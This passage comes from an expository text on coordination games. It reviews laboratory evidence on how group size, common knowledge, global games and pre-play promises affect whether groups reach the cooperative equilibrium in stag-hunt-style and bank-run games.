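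The researchers offer several explanations but could not test them against one another. In a questionnaire after the game, 16% to 22% of people in the large groups with the riskier payoffs said they had planned to withdraw at first, because it was safer, and perhaps switch to waiting later. Hardly anyone in the small groups said this. People may also have thought it more likely that 30 people out of 100 would withdraw than 3 out of 10. Or, as suggested earlier, people in small groups may have been more willing to lose money for a few rounds to set an example.

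*Coordination failure in experimental banks of different sizes* (Belotti, Campioni and colleagues, 2024) found evidence of such behaviour in even smaller groups. In Rome, 132 students played a similar game in banks of 5, 7 or 10 depositors, with new groups every round. Each depositor received 150 if everyone waited and 98 if everyone withdrew. A person who withdrew alone received 122. Waiting was the better choice if no more than 35% of the other depositors withdrew.

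| | 5 depositors | 7 depositors | 10 depositors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrew in the first round | 42% | 48% | 38% |
| Withdrew over all rounds | 50% | 83% | 88% |

Again, the small and large groups started in similar positions. If each of the others withdraws with probability 0.4, roughly the first-round rate, the chance that few enough withdraw for waiting to be the better choice is 0.48 in a bank of five, 0.54 in a bank of seven and 0.48 in a bank of ten. But the larger banks drifted towards universal withdrawal, while withdrawals in the banks of five stayed at about the same rate.

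Belotti and his co-authors also asked people in each round how many others they expected to withdraw. Among people with similar expectations, those in banks of ten were about 12 percentage points more likely to withdraw than those in banks of five. In 459 cases, someone waited even though withdrawing would have paid better in the previous round. In about half of these cases, the person still expected too many withdrawals for waiting to pay. People in small banks waited in this way more often, as one would expect if some were trying to set an example. However, each bank size had only two sessions, and the reshuffling meant that everyone in a session affected everyone else, so the study has far fewer independent observations than its thousands of individual choices.

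The reshuffling may also have made the larger banks more fragile. In these sessions, depositors in banks of seven were already moving toward withdrawal, and in banks of ten nearly everyone was withdrawing by the end. In the experiment by Arifovic and her co-authors, where membership was fixed, more than half of the groups of ten with the riskier payoffs avoided a run.

### Is doubt about the others really the cause?

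A larger group might do worse for reasons other than trust. Vespa and colleagues tested the trust explanation with the repeated game from the previous section, in which cooperation succeeds only if everyone cooperates. They varied both the number of players and the cost of cooperating, so that players in some groups of different sizes needed to be equally confident that each other player would cooperate. If doubt about individual players drives behaviour, those groups should cooperate equally often.

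At the University of Pittsburgh, 252 students each played 20 of these games, with new partners every time. After each round, they learned only whether all the others had cooperated. The table shows how they behaved in the last five games, when they had plenty of experience.

| Players and cost | Required belief about each other player | Cooperated in first rounds | Cooperated in later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
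| 2 players, $9 | 33% | 50.3% | 45.0% |
| 4 players, $9 | 69% | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| 4 players, $1 | 33% | 79.2% | 40.9% |
| 10 players, $1 | 69% | 35.7% | 18.5% |

Increasing the group size from two to four at the same cost nearly eliminated cooperation. Cutting the cost to $1 brought cooperation in groups of four back to about the level of pairs, at least in the later rounds. First rounds fit the theory less well. People were much more willing to cooperate for $1 than for $9, even when cooperating required the same belief about the others, and some cooperated for $1 whatever the others had done. In groups of ten, more than a third of the members cooperated in the first round, but in the last five games no one ever saw all nine others cooperate.

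The results also show how far people expect the others to act alike. The effect of group size rules out a belief in perfect correlation, but players might still have expected some correlation. Vespa and his co-authors estimated that, to match the data, a mixture of the two kinds of belief would have to put a weight of about 9% on perfect correlation in the first round and 3% in later rounds. As we saw, a weight of one half would protect a group of any size from coordination failure, but a weight of 9% gives a large group very little protection.

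Two further treatments support the trust explanation. In one, the experimenters changed the group size halfway through the session. When groups went from four players to two, first-round cooperation rose immediately from 18% to 60%. Groups that went from two players to four kept trying to cooperate for a while, but by the final game only 17% cooperated in the first round. Players who had mostly failed to cooperate in groups of four could therefore still cooperate in pairs.

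In the other, groups of four facing the $9 cost could chat freely before each game. Cooperation rose from almost nothing to 98.8% in the first round, and it rose to 80.6% in later rounds. The payoffs had not changed, so players without chat had lacked confidence in the others. The experimenters then tried the same chat in a game with only a one-half chance of another round. This time 30% cooperated in the first round and 4.4% afterwards. Cooperation is an equilibrium in this game only if each player is certain that the rest will cooperate, and chat could give people only some confidence in one another.

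In another version of the game, a group of four succeeded if any two members cooperated. These groups succeeded in 25.5% of rounds, while groups that needed all four members succeeded in only one round out of 1,145. Pairs, in which both members had to cooperate, succeeded in 36%. In the groups that needed only two, cooperating still cost $9 and players who held back shared in the success, so each player had reason to leave the job to someone else. The lower threshold therefore helped less than it would have if only the people who joined could benefit.

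Martínez-Martínez and Normann tested a wider range of group sizes, keeping the main payoffs the same. Participants in Düsseldorf played in groups of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9. Games lasted a minute on average, and players could change their choice at any moment. Cooperation fell steadily with group size, from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine.

The difference between groups of three and groups of four is sharper than the averages show. Pairs and groups of three often reached full cooperation, and they improved with practice. Between the first seven games and the last seven, cooperation rose by 29 percentage points in pairs and 45 in groups of three. Groups of four or more hardly ever reached full cooperation and did not improve.

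The theory correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not the level of cooperation. Each game had a 0.998 chance of continuing from one tenth of a second to the next. In a group of nine, if each of the others is equally likely to use trigger or to defect, trigger is the better choice when that chance is above 0.996. By this test, cooperation should have been attractive even in the largest groups. Either people were more pessimistic than the test assumes or, as seems likely, they did not think about the future in tenths of a second.

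The effect of size also depended on how much a lone defector could gain. When the experimenters raised that payoff from 18 to 22, with 14 each for full cooperation, people cooperated less at every group size, and the effect of size on its own was no longer statistically significant. In separate sessions, people could cooperate partially by moving a slider. Cooperation in the small groups dropped sharply, even though the slider might have allowed them to build trust in small steps. Too few people were willing to raise their own level first and wait for others to follow.

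### Where size matters less

The clearest evidence against a general effect of group size comes from Heinemann and colleagues, who found no difference between groups of 4, 7 and 10 in a broad class of coordination games, as Arifovic and her co-authors report. This conflicts less with the other experiments than it seems to, because the Heinemann group's method of comparing the game with a sure payment measures how willing someone is to take part, not what happens to a group over dozens of rounds. In both bank experiments, people's first choices did not differ reliably with group size either, and the coordination problems developed later, as people reacted to what the others had done.

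Evidence from other kinds of games is mixed. Arifovic and her co-authors cite public goods experiments, in which each person's contribution helps everyone a little and no threshold has to be met. One found larger contributions in groups of up to 100 than in small groups, and another found no difference between groups of 8 and groups of 60 or 100. Because one person's failure to contribute doesn't ruin the effort for the others, these experiments are a poor guide to games in which it does. But they show that people don't become less cooperative merely because the group is larger.

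Devetag and Ortmann argue that coordination failure is probably "the exception rather than the rule", in the laboratory and outside it. They accept that the slide to the lowest effort is real, since several other teams reproduced it with groups of 6 to 14, but they argue that van Huyck and his co-authors chose a game in which coordination is particularly hard. In experiments they review, people did better when the top outcome paid more, when a high choice cost less, or when the game went on for longer. Choosing from 101 levels of effort instead of seven also seemed to help, although that experiment had twice as many rounds, which may explain the improvement.

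In 1991, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had groups of nine play a similar game in which pay depended on the group's middle choice instead of its lowest. The groups tended to stay near the first round's middle choice, which was neither the best equilibrium nor the safest, instead of sliding to the bottom. This fits the theory about thresholds, because a single cautious person can't drag down the middle choice. But the game also had a different schedule of penalties, including possible losses for straying far from the middle, and Devetag and Ortmann warn in their survey that one cannot tell how much of the difference came from that.

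Pairs can also fail to coordinate when the payoffs are unfavourable. In a stag hunt that Russell Cooper and colleagues studied in 1992, the stag was worth 1,000 points to each hunter if both joined, and the hare was worth 800. To join, a player had to be 80% sure that the other would too, compared with 71% sure of each of the others in a minimum-effort group of three. Partners changed from game to game, and without communication, most pairs failed to reach the better outcome.

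So design matters a great deal, as Devetag and Ortmann say, but size still matters too. Most of the changes they describe lower the confidence each player needs in the others or give players more time to learn, and these would also help a small group. When experimenters have held the payoffs fixed and changed only the number of players, larger groups have done worse in many cases and no differently in others. I see no reason in these results to expect larger groups to do better in a game where one absence spoils the effort.

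### From the laboratory to real groups

Experimenters can randomly assign people to groups of different sizes and give them all the same payoffs, which nobody can do with a real community. These experiments are good evidence that adding players can itself cause coordination to fail, but weaker evidence about how often real groups fail, because the experimenter also decides what players may know and do.

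In most of these games, strangers choose simultaneously, without talking, and cannot leave or pick who they play with. Real groups seldom face all of these restrictions at once, and lifting just one of them turned near-total failure into near-total success in the Pittsburgh chat sessions. But laboratory players know exactly what everyone stands to gain and how many people must join, while members of real groups often have to guess.

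The stakes are also small. Each member of van Huyck's groups gave up 60 cents a round by ending at the bottom instead of the top, and people in the bank experiment earned about 22 euros for two hours. Someone who would risk a few cents to set an example might not risk a salary. Larger stakes might also make people think harder about how to reach the better outcome, so the small stakes could bias the results in either direction.

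We also can't simply extend the trend to larger numbers. For decades, researchers treated groups of 10 to 16 as stand-ins for crowds, but the bank experiment showed that groups of ten could behave quite differently from groups of eighty. That experiment had only four large groups for each combination of payoffs and forecasts, and none had more than 90 members. It tells us little about a market with a million depositors, who would learn of one another's withdrawals at different times and from different sources.

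Weber observes that firms and communities far larger than any laboratory group do coordinate, and suggests that this is partly because few of them started out large. But the groups we can see are also a biased sample. A firm that coordinates well survives and grows, while a thousand neighbours who never got together to drain a meadow leave no group to observe. Counting the large groups that exist would therefore make coordination look easier than it is.

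## How much must players know about what the others believe?

A hunter deciding whether to trust the others also has to ask whether they trust him, so his choice depends on both what he knows about hunting deer and what he thinks the others believe.

Two hunters, Ann and Bob, hunt in a valley that deer visit only on some days. One morning, each finds fresh deer tracks while walking alone. Both now correctly believe that there are deer in the valley, which is a first-order belief, or a belief about the world itself. But Ann doesn't know that Bob has seen the tracks. If he hasn't, he will hunt hares, and she would be better off doing the same.

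Suppose Ann had watched from behind a tree while Bob examined the tracks. She would have a correct second-order belief, a belief about what he believes. She still might not hunt the deer, because Bob didn't see her. He may go after hares because he doubts that she knows about the deer, and Ann can work this out. If they had found the tracks together, each would have seen the other looking at them, and the deer would be common knowledge, meaning that both know, both know that both know, and so on without end.

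Common knowledge makes the joint hunt possible but doesn't guarantee it. Van Huyck's groups slid to the lowest effort even though everyone knew the payoffs. Devetag and Ortmann point out that strategic uncertainty includes doubt about what other people believe and about what they think others believe. This section covers theory on how much harder coordination becomes when the players' knowledge falls slightly short of common knowledge.

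### The electronic mail game

In 1989, the economist Ariel Rubinstein published an example in which falling slightly short of common knowledge is as bad as knowing nothing. In the hunt, suppose the hare is worth 6, which raises the required belief to 0.6. Deer come to the valley on half the days, and only Ann can see whether they are there. On a day without deer, anyone who hunts stag gets nothing.

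When there are deer, Ann's computer automatically sends Bob a message. His computer confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost. Ann and Bob then each see how many messages their own computer has sent and decide whether to hunt.

On a day with deer, an average of 99 messages get through, yet neither hunter ever joins. *Rubinstein's Proof*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a general version of the argument, which runs as follows with these numbers.

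1. If Ann sees no deer, she hunts hare.
2. If Bob has received no message, then either there are no deer or the first message got lost. The chance that there are deer is only about 1%, so he hunts hare.
3. If Ann has sent a message and received no confirmation, then either her message got lost or Bob's confirmation did. The first is slightly more likely (50.3%), because a confirmation can get lost only if the message arrived. If her message got lost, Bob hunts hare, by step 2. So the chance that he joins is at most 49.7%. She needs 60%, so she hunts hare.
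4. If Bob has received one message and nothing more, then either his confirmation got lost or Ann's next message did. Again, the first is slightly more likely, and in that case Ann hunts hare, by step 3. So Bob hunts hare too.

The same reasoning applies to two messages, then three, and so on. Rubinstein himself found it hard to believe that a player who saw the number 17 on the screen would stay out.

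The argument that a lost message rules out the joint hunt works only if the hare is worth more than about half the stag, which is when hunting hare is risk-dominant. If the hare is worth 3, as in the running example, Ann needs only a 30% chance that Bob will join her, and in step 3 that chance can be 49.7%. It is then an equilibrium for Ann to hunt stag whenever she sees deer and for Bob to hunt it whenever he gets a message, although both always hunting hare is an equilibrium too.

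Oddly, the confirmations cause the trouble. If Bob's computer couldn't reply, Ann would hunt, because she would be 99% sure her message had arrived. Bob would hunt whenever he got the message, so they would catch the stag on 99% of the days with deer. But if Ann expects a confirmation and doesn't get one, her confidence falls from 99% to about 50%, and she stays home. Bob then has to worry about whether his confirmation arrived, Ann has to worry about whether he is worried, and the doubt spreads to every later message.

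Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, showed that the problem can also arise when messages are timed more realistically, and in groups of more than two whose members meet publicly but never all at once. A thousand neighbours who discuss draining the meadow in twos and threes could therefore talk for a long time without reaching common knowledge.

### When high confidence is enough

Coordination would be rare if it required common knowledge, since people can nearly always doubt whether somebody was listening. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a weaker standard in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (1989). A person p-believes something if she thinks its probability is at least p. It is common p-belief if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on. Monderer and Samet showed that when p is close enough to 1, players can do almost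 everything they could with common knowledge.

For Ann and Bob, p need only be as high as the required belief. Suppose it is common 0.6-belief that there are deer. Each hunter then thinks there is at least a 60% chance that there are deer and that the other is in the same state of mind. If both hunt stag whenever they are in that state, neither has a reason to change.

With a single message and no confirmations, it is common 0.99-belief that there are deer whenever the message arrives, and the hunt goes ahead. With confirmations, this is never common p-belief for any p above about one half. After 40 messages, Ann and Bob have dozens of levels of certain knowledge, but at some level their confidence drops to about 50%, which is too low for a hunter who needs 60%. They would be better off with moderate confidence at every level than with certainty at only the first 40.

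Players can also get around the problem if a third person sends the news. In Dimitri's *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players in the same way, so neither is waiting for the other to confirm. If the mediator's messages are reliable enough for the payoffs at stake, the players can coordinate on the risky joint action, because a player who gets the message thinks the other probably got it too.

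### Small differences of opinion about the payoffs

Even if every message arrives, hunters may judge the payoffs slightly differently. Carlsson and van Damme model this kind of doubt to choose between equilibria, using what they called global games. In a global game, the real game is one of a range of possible games, and each player observes it with a small private error.

Suppose the stag is worth 10 and needs all n hunters, as before, but the value of a hare varies from day to day. On some days a hare is worth more than 10, so everyone should hunt hare whatever the others do. On others it is worth less than 0 (perhaps the hares are diseased), so everyone should join the stag hunt even if it will fail. In between, the game is an ordinary stag hunt. Each hunter makes a private, slightly different estimate of a hare's value.

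A hunter whose estimate is just below 10 should hunt hare, because there is a good chance that at least one of the others has an estimate above 10 and will certainly hunt hare. A hunter with a slightly lower estimate can predict this and should also hunt hare, and so on down. The same reasoning works upwards from 0, where hunters are certain to join. The two chains of reasoning meet at one value, the switching point. Hunters with estimates below it join, and those with estimates above it hunt hare.

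To find the switching point, consider a hunter whose estimate falls exactly on it. Each of the others will join if his estimate is lower. The hunter can't tell whether his estimate is the lowest, the highest or somewhere in between, so he should treat every number of joiners among the others, from none to all n − 1, as equally likely. There are n such numbers, so the chance that all the others join is 1/n. Joining therefore pays 10/n on average, and he is indifferent if that equals the value of the hare.

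| Hunters | Chance that all the others join, at the switching point | Hunters join if a hare is worth less than |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1/100 | 0.10 |

If a hare is worth 3, hunters will join the stag hunt in a group of three but not in a group of four. The condition for joining is the same as the one for the stag hunt to have the highest potential. Carlsson and van Damme proved in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993) that, with two players, this reasoning forces both to choose the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors shrink towards zero. They had already applied the approach to larger groups in *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games* (1991).

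The size of the errors doesn't appear in the calculation, because a hunter is equally unsure where his estimate ranks whether the estimates differ by a lot or a little. With no errors, both equilibria exist, but even the smallest error removes one of them. Four hunters could all be sure that a hare is worth very nearly 3 and the stag far more, and the theory would still predict that they all hunt hare.

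The hunters must reason through many steps to reach that conclusion. Suppose estimates can be wrong by up to 0.1. If Ann's estimate is 3, Bob's can be as high as 3.2. He would then think hers could be as high as 3.4, and she has to allow for that. It takes 35 such steps to get from 3 to 10, where playing safe is the obvious choice.

In 1998, Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin used the same method to study currency attacks. Traders profit from selling a currency only if enough of them sell to force a devaluation. If they all see the state of the economy, then for a range of conditions there are two equilibria, one in which they attack and one in which they hold off, depending on what they expect of one another. If each sees it with a small private error, there is only one equilibrium. Morris and Shin later found that a public signal can bring back the second, unless traders' private information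 is precise enough relative to that signal. This suggested that central banks might cause instability by announcing too much, since traders can coordinate on an announcement.

### Getting the news to everyone

Hunters who want to coordinate have the opposite problem of making sure that everyone hears the same thing. Suppose someone sends each of 50 hunters a letter calling a hunt, and each letter has a 2% chance of getting lost. The chance that all 50 arrive is 0.98^50, or about 36%. If the hunt needs everyone, it fails nearly two times in three, even if everyone who gets a letter turns up.

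In a party of 50, a hunter who gets a letter thinks there is a 37% chance that the other 49 got theirs. In the running example he needs 30%, so he should still join if he expects everyone with a letter to do so. In a party of 61, the chance is just under 30%, so he should stay at home. The same is true for every other hunter, so the hunt fails even if every letter arrived.

A loudspeaker in the village square might also fail 2% of the time, but when it fails, it fails for everyone.

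| Hunters | All get their letters | All hear the loudspeaker |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 98% |
| 10 | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 36% | 98% |
| 100 | 13% | 98% |

A shared cause has this advantage, as we saw earlier when the hunters all watched the same sky. But there are easier remedies than gathering everyone in a square. If each hunter is sent two letters, and each letter independently has a 2% chance of getting lost, there is a 98% chance that all 50 hunters get at least one. Lost letters also do little harm if the hunt can succeed without everyone.

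In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe uses this difference to explain public ceremonies. He argues that a coronation or a mass rally passes on information and also lets people in the crowd see one another watching, so each learns that the rest know. He applies a similar argument to television advertising for products that are worth more to a buyer if other people buy them too, such as a computer that runs shared software. Chwe found that sellers of such products tended to advertise on the most popular programmes and to pay more for each viewer. Someone who sees an advertisement during a very popular programme knows that many others are watching, unlike someone who sees it late at night. The advertising data fit this explanation, but these sellers may also prefer popular programmes for other reasons, such as prestige.

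### Do people care whether knowledge is common?

Thomas and colleagues (2014), in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, had people choose between working alone for a guaranteed profit and working with a partner for a larger one, which they would get only if the partner also chose to work together. More people took the risk when a loudspeaker had announced the payoffs to both partners than when each had learned them privately or a messenger had told both without making the knowledge fully common. People evidently distinguish common knowledge from knowledge that two people share.

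Ananish Chaudhuri, Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher tested the distinction in larger groups in *Talking Ourselves to Efficiency* (2009). Groups of eight played the minimum-effort game and then left written advice for the group that would replace them. In one version, each newcomer saw only the advice from their own predecessor. In another, which the experimenters called almost common knowledge, everyone received the advice from all eight. In a third, the experimenter also read the advice aloud. The players already had all of this advice on paper, but groups reliably reached high effort only when it was read aloud.

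In the written version, each player could wonder whether the others had read their sheets. If a player in a group of eight is 90% sure that each of the other seven has read the advice and will follow it, the chance that all seven do is only 48%, just under the 50% that the game requires. But reading the advice aloud may also have made it sound like an instruction from the experimenter, and that alone could have changed what people did.

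Pairs seem to need less shared knowledge than larger groups. In *You Better Play 7*, Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2012) had people play a two-player version of the game for 13 rounds, with a new partner each round. Players received outside advice to choose the highest number, and the experiment varied how much they knew about whether their partner had received it too. Advice improved coordination even when players knew little about whether their partner had it, and common knowledge did not always work best. Sometimes it was enough for each player to know that the other had the advice and knew that both had it. The two experiments differ in more than group size, so they can't show that size explains the difference, but we would expect larger groups to need more shared knowledge if doubts about individual players multiply.

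### Public and private information about payoffs

*The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) reports the most direct test of global games. Their 2001 working paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, describes it at greater length. In Frankfurt and Barcelona, 345 students played in groups of 15. The safe action paid 20 in one half of the session and 50 in the other. The joint action paid an amount that varied between 10 and 90, but only if enough people chose it. The higher the amount, the fewer people had to choose it. Everyone saw the exact amount in 13 sessions, while in the other 12 each person saw a private estimate that could be wrong by up to 10.

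Nearly everyone settled on a simple rule, joining when the amount was above some level and playing safe when it was below. The table shows the average amount at which groups began to succeed in sessions with first-time players and the higher participation requirement.

| | Safe action pays 20 | Safe action pays 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff-dominant equilibrium | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Global-game prediction, public information | 44.0 | 64.0 |
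| Global-game prediction, private information | 41.8 | 66.0 |
| Observed, public information | 40.5 | 52.8 |
| Observed, private information | 44.2 | 54.7 |

Groups with public information were no harder to predict than groups with private information, as the levels varied about as much from group to group in both conditions. They should have been harder to predict if public information allowed two equilibria and private information only one. Within a group, public information made success easier to predict. A single level cleanly separated the successes from the failures in 24 of 26 cases with public information, and in 9 of 24 with private information.

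Public information helped people coordinate. Groups began to join at levels about 2.5 points lower, and they earned more. The advantage was modest, unlike the sudden switch between one equilibrium and two that the theory describes. The results are awkward for a central bank, because public information made successful attacks slightly more common, though not more erratic.

People were also bolder than the theory predicts, especially when the safe action paid 50. At the observed level of 52.8, a player had to be 95% sure of success for joining to pay more on average than the safe action. Success at that level took 7 of the 15 players, so a player needed at least 6 of the other 14 to join. If every number of joiners among those 14 is equally likely, the chance of that is only 60%. The researchers found that the public sessions were better explained by a simpler belief that each of the others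 joins independently with a probability of about two thirds. But they chose that number after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested on new data.

No group coordinated when success needed more than 12 of its 15 members. When the safe action paid 20, groups joined at lower levels if they had already played the half in which it paid 50. Success had required fewer people in that half, and the researchers suggest that this experience increased players' trust in the group.

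### Why people escape the paradoxes

The mail game and the global game both assume that people follow long chains of reasoning and expect others to do the same, but few people do. *Epistemic Experiments* (Healy, 2024) describes an experiment by Terri Kneeland in which 93% of participants chose an option that was best for them whatever anyone else did. Only 71% also acted as though they expected others to be rational, and the share fell further with each additional level of reasoning about others.

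Suppose Ann and Bob each think there is a little over a one in five chance that the other hunts stag whenever he or she knows about the deer, without worrying about confirmations. The argument in the mail game then breaks down. Bob can join after a single message, because Ann might join even if his confirmation got lost, and this possibility raises his confidence that she will join to 60%. Ann, in turn, can join once she has received a confirmation. They would then catch the stag on about 98% of the days with deer, even though both of them can follow Rubinstein's argument. Kneeland's results don't show how many people ignore confirmations in this way, but they make one in five seem quite possible.

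However, limited reasoning can also hurt a large group, because it produces the kind of mistakes described earlier that can make a stag hunt fail.

The global-game prediction may also succeed partly because it matches a rule of thumb. Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, notes that it correctly predicts a high proportion of choices when all players face the same payoffs. But in those games it coincides with the best choice for someone who treats every share of joiners as equally likely. When he gave players different payoffs, so that the two predictions differed, the rule of thumb predicted individual choices better. People may therefore act as if success had a chance of 1/n just because they have no idea how many others will join, without reasoning about private errors.

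## Can talk, promises or leaders create trust?

Hunters who are unsure of one another could talk before they set out, but how much this helps depends on what they doubt. Ann may know that Bob would rather share a stag than hunt hares, and still fear that he will lose his nerve. Or she may suspect that he doesn't want the joint hunt and would gain by slipping away once she has taken up her post. "Trust" can mean confidence that others will choose the joint action, or confidence that they prefer it to exploiting those who choose it.

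In the running example, Ann's second worry is whether Bob would get 3 or 12 for abandoning her, which determines whether he is playing an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that he wants the joint hunt, and a 50% chance that he will turn up if he wants it, the chance that he turns up is 80% × 50% = 40%, still above the 30% she needs. But a promise may do little to reassure her that he wants the joint hunt, because an exploiter would also promise to come.

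### Why a promise may tell the listener nothing

Cheap talk means messages that are free to send and bind nobody. In 1990, the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that cheap talk should have no effect in some assurance games. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) retell his example as a hunt by Artemis and Calliope, with Artemis's payoff first in each cell.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
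|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

A rabbit hunter does slightly better alone, because nobody competes for the rabbits. Artemis therefore wants Calliope to hunt stag whichever animal Artemis hunts herself. If Artemis hunts stag, her payoff rises from 0 to 9 when Calliope joins her, and if she hunts rabbits, it rises from 7 to 8 when Calliope leaves them to her. Artemis will say "I'm hunting stag" in both cases, so Calliope learns only that Artemis wants her to hunt stag, which she already knew. Calliope still needs to be 7/8 sure that Artemis will hunt stag before joining her. Harsanyi gave this argument as his reason for turning from payoff dominance to risk dominance.

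The objection applies only when a player who plays safe does better if the other cooperates. It doesn't apply to the running example, where a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, so a hunter who has settled on hares gains nothing by persuading his partner to hunt the stag.

Farrell and Rabin distinguish two properties of a message. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signaling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only when it is true. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate has neither property. In Aumann's game, a promise to hunt stag is self-committing, because a player whose partner hunts stag gets 9 by doing the same and 8 by hunting hare. It isn't self-signaling, because a player who plans to hunt hare also wants his partner to hunt stag. A promise to use trigger in the repeated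 prisoner's dilemma described earlier is likewise self-committing but not self-signaling. A player who always defects expects 7 against a trigger player and only 5 against another defector, so he too would urge his partner to use trigger. Farrell and Rabin give the example of two firms that might agree to restrict output, each of which would like the other to do so even if it planned to cheat. They note that competition law nevertheless discourages rivals from talking about prices, and that experiments support this caution.

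Farrell had already replied to Aumann in 1988 that much depends on when the speaker makes up her mind. If Artemis has chosen rabbits before she thinks about what to say, Aumann's reasoning is compelling. But if she promises to hunt stag before choosing, and thinks Calliope believed her, she expects Calliope to hunt stag and her best choice is to do the same. If she thinks Calliope doubted her, she has a reason to break the promise. Belief and doubt are therefore both consistent, and logic alone can't settle which one people will adopt.

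### What happened when people made promises

In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) tested both sides of the argument with students in Barcelona, who played ten rounds in randomly changing pairs. In the main setup, one player marked a slip of paper to show which action he intended to take, the other read it, and then both chose. In another, the sender recorded his choice before filling in the slip, and both players knew this. If both joined, each got 90, and if both played safe, each got 70. If only one joined, the player who stayed safe got 80 and the joiner got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version of the game. To do better on average by joining, a player therefore had to believe that the chance of his partner joining was above a threshold, which ranged from two thirds to seven eighths across the versions.

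| | Senders who announced the joint action | Pairs in which both took it |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | – | 16% |
| Message first, then choice | 95% | 86% |
| Choice first, then message | 82% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message first | 79% | 2% |

When people spoke before choosing, their promises were worth believing. Senders who announced the joint action took it 94% of the time overall, and 89% of the time when joining alone paid nothing. Reluctance to break a written promise doesn't explain this on its own, because senders in the prisoner's dilemma broke about nine promises in ten. When people chose before speaking, two of the six groups of players nearly always took the joint action, two soon gave it up, and two remained divided. Under his strictest statistical test, which counts each group of six people as one observation, Charness could not reliably distinguish this version from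 one without messages. Choosing first seems to have drawn people's attention to the motive for lying, although the order should make no difference to the listener, who can't see the choice either way.

In Manchester, the results were much closer to Aumann's prediction. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997), both players announced their intentions on a computer at the same time, then chose. Each person played ten rounds, with a new partner every time. The researchers compared a version of Aumann's game with a game in which someone who plays safe doesn't care what the other does. Later they added a third game, in which someone who plays safe prefers the other to play safe too.

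| | Safe player indifferent | Aumann's game | Safe player wants company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff if both join | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Payoff for playing safe if the other joins | 800 | 900 | 700 |
| Payoff if both play safe | 800 | 700 | 900 |
| Times both announced the joint action | 148 | 130 | 25 |
| Share of those times that both took it | 93% | 25% | 72% |

Anyone who joined alone earned nothing in any of these games. People promised the joint action about equally often in the first two games, but in Aumann's game they usually broke the agreement. Messages raised the share of pairs who both joined only a little in Aumann's game, from 5.5% to 18.5%, compared with a rise from 2% to 70% in the first game. The incentive to mislead may not explain the whole difference, because players also had to be surer that the other would join before joining was worthwhile in Aumann's game (88%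 instead of 80%). Without messages, however, people behaved much the same in the two games.

In the third game, people had every reason to be honest, yet they announced the safe action about half the time. Playing safe together paid 900, close to the 1,000 they would get at the better equilibrium, and Clark and colleagues calculated that announcing the safe action was the better policy, given how others responded. So people can use credible messages to settle on the worse equilibrium.

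Something other than the payoffs made promises work in Barcelona and fail in Manchester. When Charness ran the Manchester version of Aumann's game with his own procedure, every sender promised to join and 84% of pairs did. He had one speaker instead of two, used paper instead of a screen, and drew on different students, and no experiment has separated the effects of these differences. Two speakers sometimes do better than one. In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) studied a game with the same payoffs as Manchester's first game. Both players joined in none of the later rounds without messages, in 53% with one speaker and in 90% with two. A lone speaker can't be sure the listener believed him, while two people who announce the same thing can reassure each other. In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, Ellingsen and Östling use a model of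 inexperienced players to show that a second speaker can raise payoffs in some games and lower them in others.

A motive to mislead can weaken a promise, as Aumann argued, but these results contradict the claim that such a promise conveys nothing. Even a fairly reliable promise may not be reliable enough for a large group to coordinate.

### Promises in a larger group

Suppose everyone in a group promises high effort in the minimum-effort game and each person keeps the promise 94% of the time, as senders did in Barcelona. If they decide independently, the chance that all eight others in a group of nine keep their word is 61%. That is enough if a person needs to be at least 50% sure of the others to justify the risk of high effort. In a group of 15, the chance is 42%, which is too low. Hunters in the running example need to be only 30% sure, so promises this reliable could support a party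 of 20, but not 21.

Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, ran this kind of experiment with groups of nine, using van Huyck's payoffs. Before each of eight rounds, everyone sent a number from 1 to 7, and the screen showed how many people had sent each number. The messages moved groups towards the highest effort but did not guarantee success. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, in *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game*, worked out from the reported earnings that all nine people chose 7 in every round in only one of the eight groups. This is a demanding standard, since one person's lapse in one round is enough to fail it, but in this game such a lapse also costs everyone else money.

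Messages are harder to interpret when many people send them. If eight people announce 7 and one announces 4, the person who announced 4 may be confused, warning the others or proposing a compromise. Each listener also has to guess how the other eight will interpret the messages. Blume and Ortmann point out that nobody has clearly defined what a mixed set of messages means, let alone when it is credible. A mild form of Aumann's problem also arises, because someone who plans to choose 4 needs everyone else to choose at least 4 and loses nothing by announcing 7 to encourage them.

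Longer conversation may avoid some of this confusion, which could be one reason free chat worked so well for the groups of four in Pittsburgh. People who can write sentences can ask what a message meant and wait until everyone has answered.

### Leaders

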